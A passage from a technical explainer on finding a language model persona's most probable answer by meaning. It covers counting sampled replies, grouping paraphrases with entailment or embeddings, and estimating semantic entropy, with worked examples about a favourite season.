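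Declared lists are most useful when few replies are permitted. In that paper's controlled experiments, the models could answer only with one of three codes, which together accounted for more than 99.9999 per cent of the probability. An open question to a persona allows far more wordings. Some interfaces show only the most probable tokens at each position, so the probability of a wording they leave out is unknown, not zero.

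*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) combines the two methods by adding up the exact probabilities of the distinct sampled replies that share a meaning, which gives a lower bound on that meaning's probability. If a sample contains both "Autumn." and "I'd say autumn.", the probability of autumn is at least 0.29, however many times each reply appeared.

### Why likelihood scores are not class probabilities

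The sum of likelihoods includes each distinct reply only once, because counting repeats would give common replies too much weight. They would appear more often and also add a larger likelihood each time. On average, each string would contribute its probability squared, so after rescaling, the totals would approach the power distribution at power 2 instead of the meaning distribution. Yang and colleagues use this effect deliberately to estimate a sharpened distribution from ordinary samples.

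Many researchers first average the log-probabilities over a reply's tokens, the same length correction that some multiple-choice tests use. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) does this so that long replies don't contribute too much to its estimate of semantic entropy. Exponentiating the average gives a typical probability per token, not the probability of the reply. The correction can reverse the ranking of two replies. "Autumn." has three tokens including the end token, so its probability of 0.16 becomes a score of 0.54. If "As an AI, I have no preferences among seasons." has twelve tokens, its probability of 0.06 becomes a score of 0.79.

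Length-normalized scores do not add up to one over all possible replies, and dividing by their total does not restore the lost information. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) notes that summing them may favour classes with more sampled replies, and considers the average score per class as an alternative. But the average discards how often a meaning occurred, which is needed to estimate the meaning's probability. The scores may still help to detect uncertain answers, but they should not replace class shares.

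Likelihoods are even less convenient when a model reasons before it replies, because the probability of a reply is then a sum over reasoning traces. The exact probability of "Autumn." computed after one trace applies only to that trace. If the trace has already reached autumn as the answer, this probability will be close to one, even if most other traces lead to other answers. A tester could average the probability over many traces, but would still have to sample them. Counting the final replies is simpler, because every draw includes a new trace.

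### Predicting meaning probabilities from internal states

Drawing many replies to every question is slow. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, trained a small neural network to predict the probability of a meaning from a language model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. They wanted to speed up a system in which a small model drafts reasoning steps and a large model checks them. Ordinary checking compares tokens, so it can reject a step that expresses the same idea in different words.

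For the training data, each model generated 20 continuations of a piece of reasoning. The continuations were grouped by meaning, and the network learned to predict each group's share from the hidden states for the sentence, averaged over its tokens. These shares are calculated from counts, so they include the sampling error of 20 draws and any mistakes in the grouping.

The evidence that the predictions are accurate is indirect, because the main tests measured the speed and correctness of the whole system. On AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, a system built around the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-32B solved 55.3 per cent with a predictor that used all the model's layers and 40.0 per cent with one that used only the last layer. Replacing the predictions with random numbers gave 47.0 per cent, more than the last-layer predictor, which suggests that this score is a poor measure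 of how good the probabilities are. A predictor trained on science questions lost at most 2 points on mathematics, and one trained on mathematics lost about as much on science questions. Errors in the grouping did more harm. On another mathematics test, moving 10 per cent of the samples into wrong groups lowered the score from 89.2 to 86.6 per cent, and moving 30 per cent lowered it to 71.7, below the 77.5 obtained with random numbers in place of predictions.

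For a persona, a tester would need access to the model's internals and a new set of sampled answers for training. The method might be useful to a developer with thousands of questions, if its predictions matched counts on questions held back from training. Nakkiran and colleagues give some reason to expect limits. In their theory, reliable confidence depends on whether a model can predict the class of its answer before writing it. In their experiments, confidence was reliable for short answers from models without further training, but not when models reasoned first.

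### How many replies to draw

With counting, the main question is how large the sample has to be for the true leader to come out ahead. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true probabilities of the two leading meanings, and n the number of replies. Each reply adds one to the difference between their counts, subtracts one or leaves it unchanged. The expected lead as a share of the sample is p₁ − p₂, and dividing it by its standard deviation gives:

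z = (p₁ − p₂) × √n / √(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)

Under a normal approximation, the chance that the first meaning appears more often in the sample than the second is the area under the bell curve to the left of z. For autumn and declining, z is about 0.236 × √n. The table also includes a pair of meanings whose probabilities are closer.

| Replies drawn | Shares of 0.48 and 0.28 | Shares of 0.40 and 0.36 |
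|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | 56% |
| 50 | 95% | 63% |
| 100 | 99% | 68% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 93% |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the required sample. About 50 replies give 95 per cent reliability in the season example, but the closer race needs nearly 1,300. Wang and colleagues prove a bound that does not depend on the normal approximation. With K classes, the chance of choosing the wrong leader is at most (K − 1) × exp(−n(p₁ − p₂)² / (2(p₁ + p₂))). For the four rows of the season example and 100 replies, this limit is 22 per cent, while the normal approximation gives an error of 1 per cent, so the bound is useful as a guarantee but too cautious for planning a sample.

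A sample of 10 is small enough for ties to matter. An exact calculation puts autumn ahead of declining in 71 per cent of runs, level in 11 per cent and behind in 18 per cent. The approximation's 77 per cent effectively counts half the ties as wins. Spring could also lead by chance in a sample this small.

### Ties, intervals and missing meanings

Wang and colleagues break ties with a fixed rule, which makes the result reproducible but gives no evidence that the chosen meaning is more probable. If the purpose allows it, a tester can report the tie or draw another batch of a size set in advance. Drawing one reply at a time until a preferred answer takes the lead would bias the result.

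A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. If 47 of 100 replies name autumn, the standard error is √(0.47 × 0.53 / 100), or 0.05, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.57. But choosing the most probable meaning depends on its lead over the runner-up, which needs its own interval. If 28 of the same replies decline, autumn's lead is 0.19 with a standard error of 0.084, and the interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.36. The sample supports autumn as the leader, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

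The share of the most common meaning in a sample also tends to overestimate its probability, because that meaning is selected for being common in the same sample. If two meanings each have a true probability of 0.5, the top meaning in a sample of 10 has an average share of 0.62. Wang and colleagues avoid this by choosing the top meaning from one set of replies and measuring its share in another. The second share is an unbiased estimate of the chosen meaning's probability, though another meaning may be more probable. Small samples also bias estimates of semantic entropy, which need a separate correction.

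Some meanings may never appear in the sample. A meaning with probability p is absent from n independent replies with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.04, the chance of absence is 66 per cent with 10 replies, 13 per cent with 50 and 2 per cent with 100. If a meaning that the tester named in advance does not appear in 100 replies, its probability is below about 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Many meanings may be missing, however, and their combined probability may be higher than this limit. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) describes a method that uses only the counts and allows for categories outside the sample.

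Meanings missing from the sample rarely matter when one meaning is clearly the most probable, because a meaning with a probability of 0.3 would be absent from fewer than one in ten million samples of 50 replies. They matter more when the probability is spread over hundreds of answers, as it might be if someone asked a persona for its favourite book. Most of the sampled titles might then appear only once, and the most probable title might not appear at all.

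## Deciding which replies mean the same thing

To count replies by meaning, a tester must decide which replies belong together. Sampling errors shrink as the sample grows, but grouping errors usually do not. A program that wrongly separates "Autumn." from "Autumn, for the colours." will still do so in a sample of ten thousand. The grouping rule can therefore change which meaning is most common, however many replies the tester draws.

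### Entailment in both directions

Several automatic methods build on one by Kuhn and colleagues, who group replies by entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. They treat two replies as equivalent if each entails the other, and test this with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a fairly small language model that takes two passages and labels their relation as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

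The program works through the sample as follows.

1. Put the question in front of every reply. On its own, "Paris." is not a statement and entails nothing. After the question "What is the capital of France?", it has the same meaning as the full sentence.
2. Let the first reply open a class.
3. Compare the next reply with the first member of each existing class, testing entailment in both directions.
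4. If both tests give entailment, add the reply to that class. If no class accepts it, open a new one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no replies are left.

Suppose the first three replies to the season question are "Autumn.", "I don't have a favourite season." and "Autumn, for the colours." The first reply starts a class. The second contradicts it, so it starts another. The third entails the first, but not the reverse, because "Autumn." implies nothing about the colours. Applied strictly, the rule therefore puts the third reply in a class of its own, even though it names the same season as the first.

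The program can compare each reply with only one member of each class, rather than with every other reply. If 100 replies fall into four classes, this takes fewer than 400 comparisons instead of 4,950.

To check the method, Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand for each of two question sets. The program's verdicts matched theirs 92.7 per cent of the time on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, and 95.5 per cent (95.3 in their appendix) on CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage. The replies were mostly short and factual. In the main experiments, ten answers to a CoQA question fell into fewer than two classes on average, so most pairs probably did match, and a program that called every pair equivalent might also have scored well.

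The method also depends on readable replies. At a temperature of 1.5, the model often combined words from the passage into nonsense, and only 61 of the 100 verdicts the researchers checked were correct.

### When the order of comparison matters

Grouping replies by meaning requires a transitive rule, so that two replies that match a third also match each other. Mutual entailment is transitive in logic, but a program's judgements of it may not be. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their program sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so the groups may depend on the order in which replies are compared. They found no noticeable problem when they inspected the results.

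Small differences can add up over a series of matches. A program might match "Autumn." with "Autumn, I think.", then "Autumn, I think." with "Maybe autumn.", and then "Maybe autumn." with "Maybe autumn, but I'm not sure I have a favourite." The last reply is close to a refusal, even though each match seems reasonable. Whether the program puts that reply in the same class as "Autumn." depends on which reply came first in the class.

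A looser rule treats two replies as equivalent unless they contradict each other. This keeps "Autumn." and "Autumn, for the colours." together, but it is not transitive even when the program makes no mistakes. Suppose that a sample of 100 replies contains 40 that name autumn, 38 that name spring, 12 refusals, and 10 with the wording "I like the mild seasons best." The mild-seasons reply contradicts neither autumn nor spring, although those two contradict each other. The result depends on which of the three kinds of non-refusal comes first:

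| First to appear | Resulting classes | Largest class |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn | Autumn and mild seasons 50, spring 38, refusals 12 | Autumn |
| Spring | Spring and mild seasons 48, autumn 40, refusals 12 | Spring |
| Mild seasons | Autumn, spring and mild seasons 88, refusals 12 | A mixture of incompatible answers |

So the same 100 replies produce three different winners. Under strict mutual entailment, the mild-seasons replies form their own class, and autumn leads by 40 to 38 regardless of order.

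A tester can detect this problem by shuffling the replies, grouping them again several times, and checking whether the leading group changes. The tester can also avoid comparing pairs by writing a list of answers in advance, with a category for anything unexpected, and having a person or a program assign each reply to exactly one of them. Two replies then match if they have the same label, so the rule is necessarily transitive. Labels may still be wrong, but they don't depend on the order of the replies.

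### Language model judges, embeddings and graded similarity

A larger language model can replace the NLI model as the judge. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, tested a prompt from earlier work that has the judge decide, given the question and two possible answers, whether the first answer semantically entails the second. The prompt has no instructions about hedges, reasons or extra detail, so their treatment depends on the judge model. A tester can add such instructions, such as to compare only the season named and ignore how confident the reply sounds. An NLI model has no comparable way to take instructions. The drawback is that the number of calls to this larger model can grow with the number of pairs.

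Using embeddings takes less computation, because an embedding model processes each reply only once. The model converts the reply into a long list of numbers, which defines a direction in space, and texts with related meanings tend to have similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are. It is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. A program can group replies whose similarity exceeds a threshold.

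Matching by threshold is not transitive either. With a threshold of 0.5, two replies match if their directions are less than 60 degrees apart. Two replies can each lie 59 degrees from a third, on opposite sides of it, and so be 118 degrees from each other.

Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, embed each reply together with its question, then group the replies, trying different numbers of groups. They reject any grouping in which the members of a group lie, on average, too far from its most central reply. Among the rest, they favour compact groups that are far apart, and they stop adding groups when the improvement becomes small. Their method was best or tied for best at detecting wrong answers in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

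They tuned the distance limit separately for each combination, choosing the value that best distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The selected limits averaged 0.11 for one model and 0.23 for another, so a limit that suits one model may not suit the next. A tester who asks a persona for its favourite season has no correct answers to use for tuning. The method also starts its search at two groups and uses a single group only when all the embeddings are practically identical. Ten differently worded replies that all name autumn would therefore form at least two groups.

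Other methods keep a graded similarity for each pair of replies and never form classes. In one that McCabe and colleagues describe, each direction of comparison adds 1 for entailment, 0.5 for a neutral verdict and 0 for a contradiction. Two exact paraphrases score 2, while "Autumn." and "Autumn, for the colours." score 1.5, so the score preserves the one-way entailment that strict entailment discards. The scores help measure how much the replies disagree, but without classes there are no totals to compare, so there is no modal meaning.

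### Agreement with a human annotator

McCabe and colleagues compared several of these methods with human grouping. They created 131 questions with more than one correct answer, such as a request to name a continent, and drew 100 replies to each from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. A human annotator sorted the replies by meaning, and the table covers the questions whose replies fell into more than one class.

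| Method | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows index | Normalized mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, language model judge | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Entailment, NLI model | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
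| Embeddings, no fixed radius | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs on which the program and the annotator agreed about whether the replies matched. The Fowlkes–Mallows index combines the share of the program's matches that the annotator accepted with the share of the annotator's matches that the program found. Normalized mutual information measures how much one grouping reveals about the other, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

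Even the best method disagreed with the annotator on about one pair in seven. The embedding methods with a fixed radius can link replies through a chain of close neighbours, so a wide radius risks merging different answers. At a radius of 0.15, the Fowlkes–Mallows index was still 0.79, because a method that merges too much finds most of the true matches. Mutual information fell to 0.27 because much of the annotator's grouping was lost.

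The comparison has several weaknesses. It used a single annotator, so it can't show how often two people would agree. GPT-4o-mini both generated the replies and served as the language model judge. None of the three measures shows whether the program and the annotator found the same largest class. A program could misjudge many pairs of rare answers and still identify the modal meaning, or it could make fewer mistakes but split the largest class in two.

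### Why standard comparisons fail

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that the main weakness of these methods is how they compare replies, not the formula that turns the comparisons into an uncertainty score. They tested standard comparison tools on pairs of answers to factual questions and trained an embedding model to replace those tools. The table gives the average similarity scores.

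| Pair of answers | Same answer? | Standard tool | Its score | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | No | General embedding model | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| A correct and a wrong answer with the same last four words | No | Internal states of a language model | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| The shortest and longest correct answers | Yes | NLI model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
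| A full correct sentence and the bare reference answer | Yes | NLI model | 0.27 | 0.57 |

The same embedding model gave contradictory answers an average similarity score of 0.91, but it gave full sentences paired with their equivalent bare reference answers an average of only 0.36. No single threshold can therefore handle both kinds of pair. The trained model scores equivalent answers higher than contradictory ones, but only narrowly, at 0.57 and 0.45.

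The score of 0.29 for short and long answers has two possible causes. In the researchers' example, the short answer is "Charles Darwin." and the long one adds that he published *The Origin of Species* in 1859. The short answer does not entail the date, so an NLI model should reject entailment in that direction, and mutual entailment is the wrong test of whether two replies give the same answer. However, the score averages both directions, and it would have been about 0.5 or higher if the model had reliably detected that the long answers entail the short ones. The model therefore also seems to have missed many entailments that do hold.

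To train their replacement, Hoche and colleagues used correctness as a substitute for human judgements of meaning. They drew ten answers to each of 3,160 questions from the open model Llama 3.1 8B, and a larger model marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference. Two right answers to the same question should have the same meaning, while a right and a wrong answer should differ. The 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one supplied sets of three: a right answer a, another right answer b and a wrong answer w. Training reduced the following loss, where sim is the cosine similarity:

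loss = max(0, sim(a, w) − sim(a, b) + 0.2)

The loss is zero once the first right answer is more similar to the second than to the wrong one by at least 0.2. All three answer the same question, so the model cannot separate them by topic and has to rely on the differing fact. The model also reads the question with each answer.

The researchers then used the trained model in seven existing uncertainty measures and tested each on 18 combinations of language model and dataset. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it assigns a higher uncertainty to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC improved in 120 of the 126 cases. For one measure that uses class shares, the average rose from 0.612 to 0.724. The trained model took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per question, about 30 times faster than the NLI model.

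Further tests changed parts of the design and scored each version with a measure that works directly on the similarities. The full design scored 0.759 on average. Leaving out the question lowered this to 0.742. Training with wrong answers taken from other questions lowered it to 0.705, and training without any wrong answers lowered it to 0.650, below the untrained model's 0.679.

The threshold still mattered. For the measure based on class shares, the average was 0.656 with a threshold of 0.3, 0.724 with 0.5 and 0.751 with 0.7, all above the NLI version's 0.612. Hoche and colleagues kept 0.5 to avoid tuning their method on the test results.

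The 120 improvements are good evidence that better comparisons help detect wrong answers, especially since the test models and datasets were not used in training. They are less direct evidence that the classes are right, because AUROC does not measure how well the classes match human grouping. The average similarities in the table may also make the trained model look better than it is, since those pairs came from the same collection of questions as its training data.

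It is also uncertain how well the model would work on a persona's replies. Refusals would normally have counted as wrong answers in training, and the researchers never used two wrong answers as a matching pair, because wrong answers may differ from each other. They argue that the model still learned equivalence in general. In their example, two paraphrases of the false claim that Madrid is the capital of France score 0.980, and two paraphrases of the true answer score 0.975. This one example does not show that the model would group differently worded refusals together.

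### How the equivalence rule decides the winner

Even a perfect comparison tool would need a rule for which differences count. The table applies four such rules to the season example, leaving out the unlisted replies.

| Differences that count | Largest classes | Modal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference in wording | "I don't have a favourite season." 0.22; "Autumn." 0.16; "Spring." 0.14 | No favourite |
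| The season, any hedge and any reason for it | Declines 0.28; hedged autumn 0.21; spring 0.20; plain autumn 0.16; autumn with a reason 0.11 | Declines to choose |
| The season | Autumn 0.48; declines 0.28; spring 0.20 | Autumn |
| Whether the reply names a season | Names one 0.68; declines 0.28 | Names a season |

The strictest rule for grouping replies puts each distinct string in its own class, so the modal meaning is the modal string, while the loosest rule puts all replies in one class with probability 1. Someone must therefore choose a rule between these extremes before the modal meaning can determine the answer.

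The second rule separates the hedged answers, "I'd say autumn." and "Probably fall.", from the plain answer and the one with a reason. This makes declining the most probable meaning. But the table counts reasons among the autumn answers and ignores them among the refusals, although "As an AI, I have no preferences among seasons." also gives a reason. This inconsistency alone can decide the winner. Separating the two refusals reduces the largest declining class to 0.22, only 0.01 ahead of hedged autumn, and the unlisted replies, which total 0.04, could then change the result.

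The highest total rises from 0.22 to 0.28, 0.48 and 0.68 as the rules become looser. Merging classes can never lower the largest total, so a high figure does not show that the rule is good. A tester who tried several rules and kept the one with the clearest winner would tend to choose a rule that ignores too much.

Different grouping rules can give conflicting results. Suppose the totals were 0.45 for declining, 0.30 for autumn and 0.25 for spring. Grouping by season makes declining the most probable meaning. Grouping by whether the reply names a season makes naming one the most probable, at 0.55. A company could then report both that the persona usually has a favourite season and that its most common answer is that it has none.

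The effect of grouping errors depends on how they are distributed. In the season example, autumn would fall behind declining if a program split off more than 42 per cent of the autumn replies, or if it moved about 21 per cent of them into the declining class. A good tool is unlikely to make random errors on this scale, but systematic errors can reach it more easily. A program that separates "Autumn, for the colours." reduces autumn's total to 0.37. If it also fails to recognise "fall" as autumn, the total drops to 0.29, barely ahead of declining. Separating "I'd say autumn." as well leaves autumn at 0.16, behind declining.

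Checking a random selection of pairs may therefore not be enough. A tester can also read the most common wordings in the two leading classes and in any large classes that might belong with them. This takes little time and checks for the errors most likely to change which class leads.

### Whether the question settles the rule

One way to solve this problem is to use the question to decide which differences between replies matter. A question has a set of possible answers, and two replies are equivalent if they give the same answer. McCabe and colleagues relied on this idea when they wrote their test questions. They point out that a request to name a continent has seven possible correct answers, while a request to name all the continents has one, a list of all seven.

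By this standard, the third rule in the table is the right one for the season question. The question is which season the persona likes best, so replies that name different seasons give different answers, and replies that differ only in a reason or a hedge give the same answer. This explains why it seems natural to pool "Autumn." with "Probably fall." but not with "Spring." The rule that merges autumn with spring would fit a different question, whether the persona names a season at all.

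Refusals fit this account less well, because the question assumes that the persona has a favourite. "I don't have a favourite season" rejects that assumption, while "I'd rather not say" does not. Neither reply names a season, and the question doesn't determine whether they should count as the same answer, so the tester has to decide. The difference matters if the purpose is to describe the persona's tastes, because a persona that declines to name its favourite still has one.

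Hedges can also be part of an answer. If someone asks whether a mushroom is safe to eat, "Yes." and "Probably." should not be in the same class, because a sensible person would act differently on them. Someone who asks whether a film is worth watching may have no reason to separate the two replies, even though the question has the same form. So the right rule depends partly on what the person asking intends to do with the answer.

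The account has more difficulty with vague questions. Suppose that someone asks a persona what kind of music it likes, and the replies have the following invented probabilities:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| Jazz | 0.34 |
| Folk | 0.26 |
| Baroque music | 0.16 |
| Romantic piano music | 0.14 |
| Opera | 0.10 |

If each row counts as a separate kind of music, jazz is the modal meaning. If baroque music, Romantic piano music and opera all count as classical, the modal meaning is classical music, with 0.40. Both groupings are reasonable readings of "kind of music", and the replies mix broad categories with narrow ones. Jazz leads under the narrow grouping partly because it is a broad term. If the jazz replies had named bebop, swing and other styles instead, that grouping would have divided jazz in the same way as classical music.

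A reply that names more than one answer, such as "Jazz and opera", is hard to classify because a meaning class can contain only replies that match each other. The tester can open a separate class for each combination or count only the first item named. Counting the reply once for jazz and once for opera shows how often the persona mentions each, but the shares can then add up to more than 1, so they no longer form a meaning distribution.

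A tester can make the question more precise by asking for a broad genre or a particular style, but the new replies may not show which answer the persona would favour when asked the vague question. If users will ask the vague question, the tester can choose two levels of detail in advance and report the most common answer at each. In the music example, the tester would report that classical music is the most common broad genre, at 0.40, and jazz is the most common single reply, at 0.34.

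## Measuring how concentrated the meanings are

Two personas can have the same modal meaning but behave very differently. One might name autumn in 95 per cent of its replies, while another names it in 48 per cent and divides the rest among refusals and other seasons. Semantic entropy measures this difference in concentration with a single number. Researchers developed it to find questions that a model is likely to answer wrongly, and most of the evidence about it comes from that use.

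### Entropy over meanings and over strings

The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p bits, which is zero for a certain outcome. Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Semantic entropy applies this to the meaning distribution:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) × log₂ P(c | x), summed over all meaning classes c

For the season example, with the unlisted replies treated as one class, the calculation is as follows.

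| Meaning class | Probability | Surprise (bits) | Probability × surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 0.48 | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| Declines to choose | 0.28 | 1.84 | 0.51 |
| Spring | 0.20 | 2.32 | 0.46 |
| All else | 0.04 | 4.64 | 0.19 |

The total is about 1.67 bits. A persona that always gave the same answer would have a semantic entropy of zero, and four equally probable meanings would give 2 bits, the maximum for four classes. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an equivalent number of equally probable meanings, here about 3.2.

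The same formula applied to the eight listed strings, with the unlisted replies again as one item, gives 3.00 bits. The difference comes from variation in wording:

entropy over strings = semantic entropy + Σ P(c | x) × entropy of the wordings within c

The wordings have an entropy of 1.96 bits within autumn, 0.75 within declining and 0.88 within spring. Weighted by the class probabilities, these add up to 1.33 bits, so nearly half of the entropy over strings comes only from how the persona phrases its answers. Training the persona to word its answers more briefly could lower the entropy over strings without changing the semantic entropy of 1.67 bits.

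Many papers use natural logarithms, which give the entropy in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), so figures from different papers may need converting before they can be compared. Kuhn and colleagues, who introduced semantic entropy, calculate that pooling "Paris" with "It's Paris" in their illustration lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33 nats.

### Estimating semantic entropy from a sample

The simplest estimate puts each class's share of the sampled replies into the formula. Suppose ten replies to the season question contain five for autumn, three refusals and two for spring. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the estimate is 1.49 bits. This estimate needs only the text of the replies. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls it the discrete version.

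Their main version uses token probabilities. It adds up the likelihoods of the sampled replies in each class, then divides each class's total by the sum for all classes so that the results add up to one. If the ten replies include all eight listed strings, the class totals are 0.48, 0.28 and 0.20. Dividing by their sum, 0.96, gives 0.50, 0.29 and 0.21, and the entropy is again 1.49 bits. Both estimates are below the true 1.67 bits, mainly because neither includes the unlisted replies.

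Farquhar and colleagues use length-normalized scores instead of the exact likelihoods, although they admit that this has little theoretical justification. As the sample grows, the count-based estimate approaches the semantic entropy under the chosen sampling settings, while the length-normalized estimate generally approaches a different number. The difference seems to matter little for detecting errors, since the two estimates performed about equally well. McCabe and colleagues also found that the class shares from the two methods were nearly identical on average. A tester who has already counted replies by meaning therefore gains little from adding likelihoods.

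The formula that Kuhn and colleagues published in 2023 is different from both:

estimate = −(1/k) × Σ log P(c | x), summed over the k distinct classes in the sample

This is not, in general, an unbiased estimator of semantic entropy, although they describe it as one. It averages over distinct classes, so a class with a probability of 0.04 gets the same weight as one with 0.48. Averaging the surprise over all sampled replies would count common classes more often, and would be unbiased if the class probabilities were known exactly. Once a sample of the season replies contains all four classes, the formula gives (1.06 + 1.84 + 2.32 + 4.64) / 4, or 2.47 bits, and drawing more replies does not bring it closer to the semantic entropy of 1.67 bits. In their Paris illustration, it would give 1.20 nats instead of 0.33 if both meanings appeared in the sample.

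This flaw does not invalidate the experimental results, because they depended only on whether wrong answers received higher scores than right ones, and a score that gives rare meanings too much weight can still rank answers well. But the score can't be read as an amount of entropy. The 2024 version removes the problem by weighting each class by its estimated probability.

### Why small samples give too low a figure

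Even with the correct formula, an entropy estimate from counts is too low on average. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Two flips match half the time, which gives an estimate of 0 bits, and differ half the time, which gives an estimate of 1 bit, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits. Chance makes the shares in a small sample more uneven than the true probabilities, and uneven shares have lower entropy. The sample also misses some classes entirely.

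For the season example, an exact calculation gives an average estimate of 1.44 bits from ten replies. With 100 replies the average is about 1.65, close enough to the true value of 1.67 for most purposes. The bias is much larger when there are many possible answers. Ten replies can never give an estimate above log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, but if a persona chose its favourite book from a thousand equally probable titles, the true entropy would be 9.97 bits.

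Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in an area from the animals they have caught. McCabe and colleagues apply their methods to meanings. They call the number of possible meaning classes the semantic alphabet size, and estimate it from the number of singletons, which are classes that appear only once. Many singletons suggest that more classes remain to be found. With n replies in k classes, of which f are singletons, the Good–Turing method estimates:

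coverage = 1 − f/n

alphabet size = k / coverage

The coverage is the estimated share of the total probability that belongs to the classes already seen. It works best for estimating the number of classes when they are about equally probable. If many classes are rare, the estimate is likely to be too low.

Chao and Shen's entropy correction uses the same coverage. It multiplies each class's share by the coverage, which leaves some probability for unseen classes. It then divides each class's term in the entropy formula by the estimated chance that a class of that size would appear in the sample, so that the rare classes in the sample also account for the ones it missed.

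Suppose ten season replies contain five for autumn, three refusals, one for spring and one for winter. There are two singletons, so the coverage is 0.8 and the estimated alphabet size is 5. The correction changes the shares from 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.24, 0.08 and 0.08, and raises the entropy from 1.69 to 2.09 bits. The true value is 1.67, so the correction makes this estimate worse. It reduces the error over many samples but can increase it in a single sample.

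The Good–Turing estimate of alphabet size is undefined when every reply is a singleton, because coverage is then zero. McCabe and colleagues combine it with a second estimate, calculated from how strongly the replies in each pair entail each other. Their hybrid method uses the larger of the two estimates, or the second if every reply is a singleton. They tested it on five open models with up to 12 billion parameters, comparing estimates from ten replies with a reference value from 100. The table shows the mean squared errors for Llama 3.1 8B.

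| Questions | Counts alone | Chao–Shen correction | Hybrid correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Their own set (several correct answers) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 1.68 | 1.06 | 0.80 |

The hybrid had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. But the reference values were likelihood-weighted estimates, which the researchers found also tend to be too low. The researchers also took the grouping as given. A program that wrongly separates paraphrases raises the entropy, so grouping errors can hide or even outweigh the downward bias caused by small samples.

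*Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* instead fits a model of how the class probabilities are distributed and calculates the entropy from it. For a tester who has already drawn 100 replies to find the modal meaning, such corrections matter mainly when many classes contain only one reply.

### How well it detects wrong answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT language models with up to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA and drew ten answers per question. A program counted an answer as correct if it shared a long enough sequence of words with the reference answer. For the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, where 0.5 is chance.

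Counting the distinct meanings did nearly as well on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.79, but reached only 0.66 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the sampled answers had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when the model answered wrongly and 1.89 when it answered correctly. The best sampling temperature for detecting errors was 0.5, a compromise between accurate answers and varied ones. A tester would use a different temperature to estimate the model's own meaning distribution.

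Farquhar and colleagues published a larger study in *Nature*. They tested six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine and arithmetic. Each model gave ten sentence-length answers to each question, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 compared them for entailment. The model also gave one further answer at a temperature of 0.1, and the researchers marked that answer as right or wrong. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

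| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings, adjusted for length | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

Pooling paraphrases raised the score about 0.10 above that of ordinary entropy. The averages for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. One reported failure came from the way answers were grouped. When asked when a television service was launched, a model sometimes gave the year and sometimes the exact date in the same year. The program treated these as different meanings and flagged the answer as uncertain.

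They also adapted the method to long replies, which may agree on some points and differ on others. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-known people, from which the researchers extracted 150 factual claims. A program generated questions that each claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The entropy of these answers together with the original claim, averaged across the questions, identified false claims better than asking the model directly. The same approach could work for a persona that gives long replies, since a tester can check one claim at a time instead of comparing whole paragraphs.

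Later comparisons have been less favourable to the original method. McCabe and colleagues ranked several uncertainty measures by how well they detected wrong answers. Their hybrid estimate of alphabet size and the one calculated from pairwise entailment both did better than every direct estimate of semantic entropy, including the likelihood-weighted one. Only one other measure, a more complicated one based on graded similarities, was comparable. An estimate of how many different answers a model might give can therefore detect wrong answers better than the entropy, even though it ignores how the probability is divided among them.

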